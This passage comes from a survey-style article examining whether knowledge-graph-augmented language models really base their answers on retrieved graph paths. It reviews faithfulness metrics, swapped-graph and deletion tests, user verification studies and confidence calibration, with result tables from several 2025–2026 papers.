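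The formula can accept a step that states the wrong relation. If a step names both entities of a triple, it passes with a relation similarity of only 0.1, because (0.1 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 0.7. For example, "Sydney is the capital of Australia" could pass because Freebase links Sydney to Australia by another relation. Such mistakes seem to be uncommon. Two experts checked 100 ChatGPT responses, and the program was right in 95% of the cases it called faithful and 86% of those it called unfaithful. It rejects good reasoning more often than it accepts bad reasoning, which makes the models look somewhat worse than they are.

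The table shows F1 scores for four of the models and the average of all six. The share of right answers without a faithful chain is approximate because it is calculated from the two scores beside it.

| Model | CWQ, answer | CWQ, faithful chain | Right answers without one (%) | GrailQA, answer | GrailQA, faithful chain | Right answers without one (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 36.5 | 25.2 | 31 | 16.4 | 2.1 | 87 |
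| Vicuna, 33 billion | 44.5 | 15.9 | 64 | 18.3 | 1.0 | 95 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 49.8 | 34.0 | 32 | 22.1 | 2.9 | 87 |
| ChatGPT | 49.9 | 37.1 | 26 | 23.7 | 4.2 | 82 |
| Average of six | 42.3 | 26.5 | 37 | 18.8 | 2.3 | 88 |

More than a third of the right answers on CWQ, and nearly nine in ten on GrailQA, came with reasoning that the program did not confirm against Freebase. Some of that reasoning may have been sound, because the program counts a true step as an error if Freebase lacks the fact. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the graph is complete.

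The paper also concludes that the gap between answers and reasoning widens as models grow. Measured in percentage points, it does widen on GrailQA, but as a share of right answers, the gap was smallest for ChatGPT on both test sets. All six models are now old, and newer ones may differ. The experiment shows that right answers often come with reasoning that does not support them, but it cannot show whether a model used the reasoning that passed the evaluation to reach its answer.

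### Paths that exist but lead elsewhere

Constrained decoding guarantees that a path exists in the graph, so a study can measure separately whether the path supports the answer. For a 2026 master's thesis, *Measuring Contextual Adherence in LLM-based Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs*, Dell'Oro reran GCR on 1,462 WebQSP questions, with ten paths per question. All 14,620 paths were in the graph, but only 67% contained a shortest route from an entity in the question to an accepted answer. For 95% of the questions, at least one of the ten paths did, so the model that wrote the final answer usually had a usable path.

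Hernandez, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Path Matters*, tested support more strictly, against an annotated path for each question. Their models, with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, follow links through the graph. At each entity, a program lists the outgoing links, and the model picks one and decides whether to stop. The last entity is the answer. Every path therefore exists in the graph and directly determines the answer, so the only doubt is whether the path supports the answer.

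They measured support by Path Edit Distance, the number of links that one would have to add, remove or replace to turn the model's path into the annotated one:

```
annotated:  Canberra → capital of → Australia → prime minister → Anthony Albanese
walked:     Canberra → country    → Australia → prime minister → Anthony Albanese
distance:   1
```

KINSHIP is a graph of family relations among 24 people, and MQuAKE-ST has 38,516 entities. The annotated paths average about 2.6 links on KINSHIP and 2.5 on MQuAKE-ST questions with a single answer.

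| Walker | KINSHIP, right (%) | KINSHIP, distance | MQuAKE-ST, right (%) | MQuAKE-ST, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 94.1 | 0.21 | 89.4 | 0.36 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 91.1 | 0.16 | 72.8 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3 8B | 82.2 | 0.45 | 82.4 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.6 | 0.83 | 35.1 | 2.23 |
| Program that takes the shortest route to a known answer | – | 2.10 | – | 1.67 |

Hernandez and colleagues stress that accuracy and path quality can favour different models, as they do on KINSHIP. But the difference there is three questions out of 101, and on MQuAKE-ST the more accurate models in the table also followed the annotated paths more closely. The last row of the table gives stronger evidence. A program that is given the correct answers and takes the shortest path to one of them differs from the annotated path by 1.67 links out of about 2.5. Reaching the right entity is therefore weak evidence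 that the path is right, which also casts doubt on using shortest paths to train RoG, GCR and SubgraphRAG.

In a further experiment, the models searched in the style of Think-on-Graph and then wrote an answer freely. When the search kept three paths, Qwen3's best path ended at a right answer for 39.3% of questions, but its written answer was right for 69.3%. For at least 43% of its right answers, then, the best path did not end at a right answer. The model could have taken these answers from the other two paths, so a run that kept only one path is a better test. In that run, the path ended at a right answer for 54.7% of questions and the written answer was right for 70.0%, so at least 22% of the right answers were not at the end of the path. Some of these may have come from an earlier point on the path and others from memory.

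### Knowledge-Grounded Rate and Faithful-F1

A system's own log can show which component produced an answer. *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) turns this into a score. In its system, CCoR, a language model builds a query from two chains of relations. For a question asking which American directors have worked with a winner of the Best Actor Oscar, the main chain leads from the award to its winners and then to the directors. The second chain looks up the directors' nationalities and keeps the Americans. Earlier systems often leave the nationality check to the model's memory, so they might include Tom Hooper, who is British.

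Each question gets a weight according to the source of its final answer:

| Source of the final answer | Weight |
|---|---|
| A query on the graph returned it | 1 |
| The graph supplied partial results, and the model finished from memory | 0.5 |
| The model answered from memory alone | 0 |

Think-on-Graph's answer to the "majority party" question, where the graph supplied the prime minister and memory supplied his party, would earn 0.5. The two scores are:

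```
Knowledge-Grounded Rate (KGR) = average weight over all questions
Faithful-F1                   = KGR × F1
```

Suppose a system answers ten questions, six by querying the graph, two with partial help from it and two from memory. Its KGR is (6 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 2 × 0) / 10 = 0.70. If its F1 is 0.60, its Faithful-F1 is 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42. The table shows the results with GPT-4.1-mini, in percent.

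| System | WebQSP, F1 | WebQSP, KGR | WebQSP, Faithful-F1 | CWQ, F1 | CWQ, KGR | CWQ, Faithful-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No graph | 47.7 | 0 | 0 | 32.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Think-on-Graph | 57.5 | 56.5 | 32.5 | 41.2 | 30.3 | 12.5 |
| Plan-on-Graph | 64.0 | 63.3 | 40.5 | 42.2 | 37.1 | 15.7 |
| CCoR | 78.0 | 90.4 | 70.5 | 57.8 | 69.1 | 39.9 |

Think-on-Graph's KGR of 30.3% on CWQ implies that it answered between about 39% and 70% of the questions from memory alone. The lower figure assumes that every grounded answer earned only half a point, so that 60.6% of the answers had some grounding. The upper figure assumes that every grounded answer earned a full point. Sun and colleagues had estimated the share at roughly 20%, but they counted only correct answers and used an older model.

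KGR covers wrong answers as well as right ones, so neither it nor Faithful-F1 gives the share of correct answers that were ungrounded. For example, two systems could each answer half their questions correctly and ground half their answers, but the first grounds all its correct answers, while the second grounds only its wrong ones and gets the right ones from memory. Both get a KGR of 0.5 and a Faithful-F1 of 0.25. Multiplying each question's weight by its F1 before averaging would give the first system 0.5 and the second 0.

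A full weight of 1 also does not mean that the path supports the answer. For example, a query that follows "head of state" and returns Charles III receives that weight. Liu and colleagues designed both the measure and the system that scores best on it.

KGR still helps show what a component does. Without the chain for conditions, CCoR's F1 on CWQ fell from 57.8 to 52.0, while its KGR fell from 69.1 to 49.8. The model could often judge the conditions correctly from memory, so F1 alone would not have shown most of the difference.

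### GRACE: one question, five graphs

When a model reads triples and then writes its answer, a log cannot establish whether the triples caused the answer, so researchers change the triples. *GRACE* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) does this for 4,028 questions with facts from Wikidata, changing only the graph while the question and its four answer options stay fixed. In one example, the question is which currency people use in the country whose capital is Paris. The options include the true answer, a false answer that one of the graphs supports, and "Insufficient information to answer".

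The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3.5-35B in two set-ups. In one, the model always received a graph. In the other, a program read only the question, predicted whether the model could answer unaided, and fetched the graph for 32% of cases.

| Graph | Change | Accepted answer | Graph always given (%) | Graph given in 32% of cases (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | none | euro | 60.9 | 59.5 |
| Broken | a necessary link removed | insufficient information | 54.6 | 55.6 |
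| Similar entities added | French franc appears as a former currency | euro | 59.3 | 58.5 |
| Popular entities added | the European Union, Berlin and others appear | euro | 59.9 | 59.2 |
| Swapped | French franc replaces euro | French franc | 42.4 | 32.7 |

The swapped graph differs from the intact one only in the name at the end of the path, so a model that read its answers off the graph would have scored about the same with both. Accuracy was 18.5 points lower with the swapped graph, which means that at least 30% of the answers that were right with the intact graph did not follow the graph when it changed. In some of those cases, the model may have read the altered path and rejected it rather than ignoring it.

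The last column supports the same reading. Withholding the graph in two thirds of cases lowered the score by only 1.4 points when the graph was intact, so the path was mostly unnecessary on those questions. The drop was 9.7 points when the answer had been swapped.

With the broken graph, the model chose "insufficient information" 54.6% of the time and otherwise gave an answer that the graph no longer supported. The 54.6% figure may overstate how often the model noticed that the chain was incomplete, because about 99% of the broken graphs contained an "Unknown entity" label, which a model could learn to react to instead.

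Pham and colleagues then trained a network to mark the relevant triples and added its marks to the prompt. Accuracy rose from 62.8% to 69.0% with the intact graph and by 7.6 points with the swapped one, so the marks made the model follow the graph more. With the broken graph, accuracy fell from 55.4% to 47.4%, because marking the relevant triples that remained encouraged the model to answer without the missing one. Another component estimates whether the whole graph is sufficient and makes the system abstain if it isn't. This raised accuracy with the broken graph to 67.9%, but the system also abstained on some answerable questions, and accuracy with similar entities added fell two points below the level without any marks.

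Because the question stays the same, any difference in results between two graphs must come from the graphs or from chance, and with 4,028 questions, chance is unlikely to explain much of it. However, the results cover only one answering model and multiple-choice questions. The design also changes the whole supplied graph, so it shows that the evidence affected the answers but not that any one displayed path did.

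### Graphs that contradict what the model learned

Dell'Oro made the same kind of swap with open questions. He replaced the names of the accepted answers everywhere they occurred in each WebQSP graph, at four levels of change. The first three were a slight change, a significant one and a comical one, and the fourth was, for most answers, a random string of eight characters. The original name was no longer in the graph, so a model that gave it had almost certainly answered from memory. The table shows the results for GPT-4.1-nano, which answered 58% of the questions correctly without a graph.

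| Version of the graph | GCR, follows graph (%) | GCR, original answer (%) | GCR, neither (%) | RoG, follows graph (%) | RoG, original answer (%) | RoG, neither (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 87 | – | 13 | 80 | – | 20 |
| Slight | 64 | 10 | 26 | 50 | 21 | 30 |
| Significant | 52 | 11 | 37 | 39 | 20 | 41 |
| Comical | 63 | 10 | 27 | 42 | 25 | 33 |
| Random characters | 24 | 21 | 55 | 7 | 35 | 58 |

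GCR's accuracy was 87% on the unaltered graph. After a slight change to the names, 64% of its answers followed the graph, although GCR still found a correct path for 91% of the questions. The paths do influence most answers, since a model could hardly guess an invented name, but considerably fewer than the 87% accuracy suggests.

GCR followed the altered graph more often than RoG, perhaps because it passes the answering model ten paths, each with a proposed answer. Switching to the full-size GPT-4.1 did not make RoG follow the altered graph more often, though Dell'Oro ran that model on only 86 questions. It gave the original answer 30% of the time after a slight change and 57% of the time with random characters. A model is sensible to reject a random string as the answer to "Who is Niall Ferguson's wife?", so the last row measures common sense as much as reliance on the graph.

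When a model's answer follows the graph, that is evidence that the graph caused the answer, but following the graph is not always desirable. Dell'Oro cites ClashEval, an earlier test with text documents, in which models read a false document about a question they had answered correctly without help. GPT-3.5 then answered wrongly in 62.6% of cases and GPT-4o in 31.3%.

### HopQA: readable, shuffled and absent graphs

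A language model may answer factual questions from memory instead of from the graph. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Evidence Is Not Enough*, tried to avoid this with HopQA, which asks only how many hops separate two nodes. The answer is a number from one to five, each equally common, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. Their system samples part of the graph around the two nodes and passes it to Llama-3-8B as vectors instead of text. They tested it with the normal input, with no graph, and with a shuffled graph that has the same vectors in scrambled order.

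| Graph | Readable (%) | Absent (%) | Shuffled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBLP (academic publications) | 34.0 | 15.0 | 6.0 |
| Biomedical relations | 57.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| GoodReads (books) | 76.6 | 9.8 | 34.2 |
| PubMed (citations) | 52.0 | 19.5 | 51.3 |

Comparing all three conditions separates effects that a single comparison would mix up. On the biomedical graph, the system scored nearly as well with no graph, so it had learned some other cue, and 57.8% is not evidence that it read the graph. On PubMed it needed the graph, but the order of the vectors made almost no difference. The graph's arrangement clearly mattered only on GoodReads and DBLP, and on DBLP a scrambled graph was worse than none. Aglionby and Teufel instead gave each question another question's subgraph, which tests whether relevant content matters, not whether the model can read its arrangement.

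These figures come from a single training run per graph. The task also has no named relations to interpret, so the results may not carry over to questions that involve them, such as questions about prime ministers.

In a second test, on PubMed, the system had to say whether a path existed and name a valid first step. It was right about whether a path existed in 96.6% of cases and got both parts right in 59.8%. So for more than a third of its correct answers, it did not name a valid first step of a path that would justify them.

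Guo and colleagues also report that G-Retriever scored 0.0% on all four graphs, which they present as a failure to use graph evidence. Much of this failure was due to format, because G-Retriever never answered with a bare number. When the researchers took the first number in its response, it scored between 20% and 46%.

### Removing parts of a path

A system can also run such a test on its own answers and show the user the result. *KGRAG-Ex* (Balanos, Chasanis and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to build a medical graph from reference articles. For each exam question, it finds the shortest path between the question's entities, and a language model answers using text written from that path. The system then removes one node, link or triple at a time and has the model answer again. It reports the element whose removal most often changed the answer.

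Their worked example shows how such an explanation can go wrong. The question describes a baby whose missing kidneys led to too little amniotic fluid, which left the lungs underdeveloped, and asks whether this is an association, a dysplasia, a sequence or a syndrome. Doctors call it the Potter sequence, so "a sequence" is right.

| Version of the path | System's answer |
|---|---|
| Complete: underdeveloped lungs → persistent pulmonary hypertension → too little amniotic fluid | an association |
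| Pulmonary hypertension removed | a sequence |
| Link between hypertension and amniotic fluid removed | a sequence |
| The whole triple with that link removed | an association |

The path was in the graph and apparently caused the model's answer, but that answer was wrong, and the model answered correctly when the path was damaged. The message for the user describes persistent pulmonary hypertension as "the most important condition for answering the question", which a reader could easily take as a reason to believe the answer.

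The last two rows are also hard to reconcile. Removing a link changed the answer, but removing the link together with its triple did not. Perhaps the wording of the generated text matters more than the missing fact, or the model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. Asking the unaltered question several times would show how much they vary.

Balanos and colleagues report that removing whole triples generally had the strongest effect. Their table lists 128 examples from one exam collection, MedMCQA: 41 for nodes, 30 for links and 57 for triples. Because these counts add up to the total, the table seems to compare the kinds of removal with one another. It doesn't give the share of all answers that changed when something was removed, which is needed to judge how far the system relies on its paths.

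As in any deletion test, the model may also answer from memory. Swapping in false facts, as GRACE does, avoids this problem, but removal is more practical for a live system because nobody has to invent them. An explanation took about 20 model calls, compared with more than 60 for an older method that removes words from retrieved text.

### Whether people catch more mistakes with a path

No study appears to have shown a graph path to one group of people and not to another, and then counted the wrong answers each group caught, though two studies come close.

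*The Role of Visualization in LLM-Assisted Knowledge Graph Systems* (2025) reports a study of 14 people using LinkQ, in which a language model writes queries for a knowledge graph. Seven checked answers by following links to the graph's entries. To confirm the birthplace of the 2019 Wimbledon winner, for instance, participants opened the entry for Novak Djokovic, checked that he had won that year, and looked up where he was born. Five cross-checked related facts in the graph, and eight worked with the model to correct its queries. Participants were less confident in answers they could not verify through the links. The study shows that people will use a graph to check answers, but it does not show that this helps them find more errors.

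*VArify* (2026) examined what behaviour indicates that users of a GraphRAG system check too little, and which parts of the interface they use. In hour-long sessions, participants used the system to answer quiz questions about food science. To plant errors, the program sometimes shuffled which partial answer belonged to which part of the question before the model wrote its response. The first stage used a single baseline interface, so there was no comparison group without the graph. The number of visible errors also varied because the system wrote its responses live.

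The missing comparison matters because seeing a path might make people worse at spotting mistakes. A path that exists in the graph looks like proof, and few users would notice if it answered a slightly different question.

### Estimating when to trust an answer

If users cannot easily judge a path, a system could at least state how confident it is. The statement is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Researchers measure this by expected calibration error. They group answers by stated confidence, take the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps by group size. Suppose a system gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, of which 70% are right, and 40 answers at 60% confidence, of which 55% are right:

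```
calibration error = 0.6 × |0.90 − 0.70| + 0.4 × |0.60 − 0.55| = 0.14
```

Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust*, found that a plain system with graph facts in its prompt was badly overconfident. Their method, Ca2KG, prompts the model three times. The first prompt is normal, the second tells the model to assume its answer was wrong because the retrieved facts were poor, and the third tells it to assume it misused the facts. The table shows results with GPT-3.5. RC-RAG, an earlier method, uses similar prompts.

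| Test set | Plain, accuracy (%) | Plain, calibration error | RC-RAG, accuracy (%) | RC-RAG, calibration error | Ca2KG, accuracy (%) | Ca2KG, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaQA, one hop | 55.4 | 0.433 | 87.4 | 0.112 | 87.6 | 0.067 |
| MetaQA, three hops | 17.7 | 0.821 | 81.5 | 0.084 | 89.6 | 0.055 |
| WebQSP, one hop | 34.0 | 0.646 | 70.4 | 0.302 | 76.9 | 0.196 |
| WebQSP, three hops | 3.1 | 0.908 | 79.4 | 0.139 | 81.9 | 0.108 |

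The plain system is a weak baseline because its accuracy was only 3.1%, while other systems in this period answered most WebQSP questions correctly. That accuracy and its calibration error of 0.908 imply an average confidence of about 94%. RC-RAG is a fairer comparison, and Ca2KG improves on it by 0.03 to 0.11.

The method is also simpler than Ren and colleagues describe, because their "causal calibration index" reduces to a vote among three answers, with a confidence of 0.33, 0.67 or 1. The index multiplies an answer's average probability across the three prompts by a factor for how stable that probability is. But they instruct the model to set the probability under every prompt to the number of times the answer appeared, divided by three, so the probabilities are identical across prompts and the stability factor is always 1.

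Agreement among three attempts can be a reasonable sign that an answer is right, but it doesn't show that the answer came from the graph. A model that knows from memory that Albanese is prime minister would give his name all three times, whatever path the system displayed. GRACE includes a component that estimates whether the graph has enough information to answer a question. This addresses the graph's support for an answer more directly, and the component's errors on answerable questions show how hard that support is to judge.
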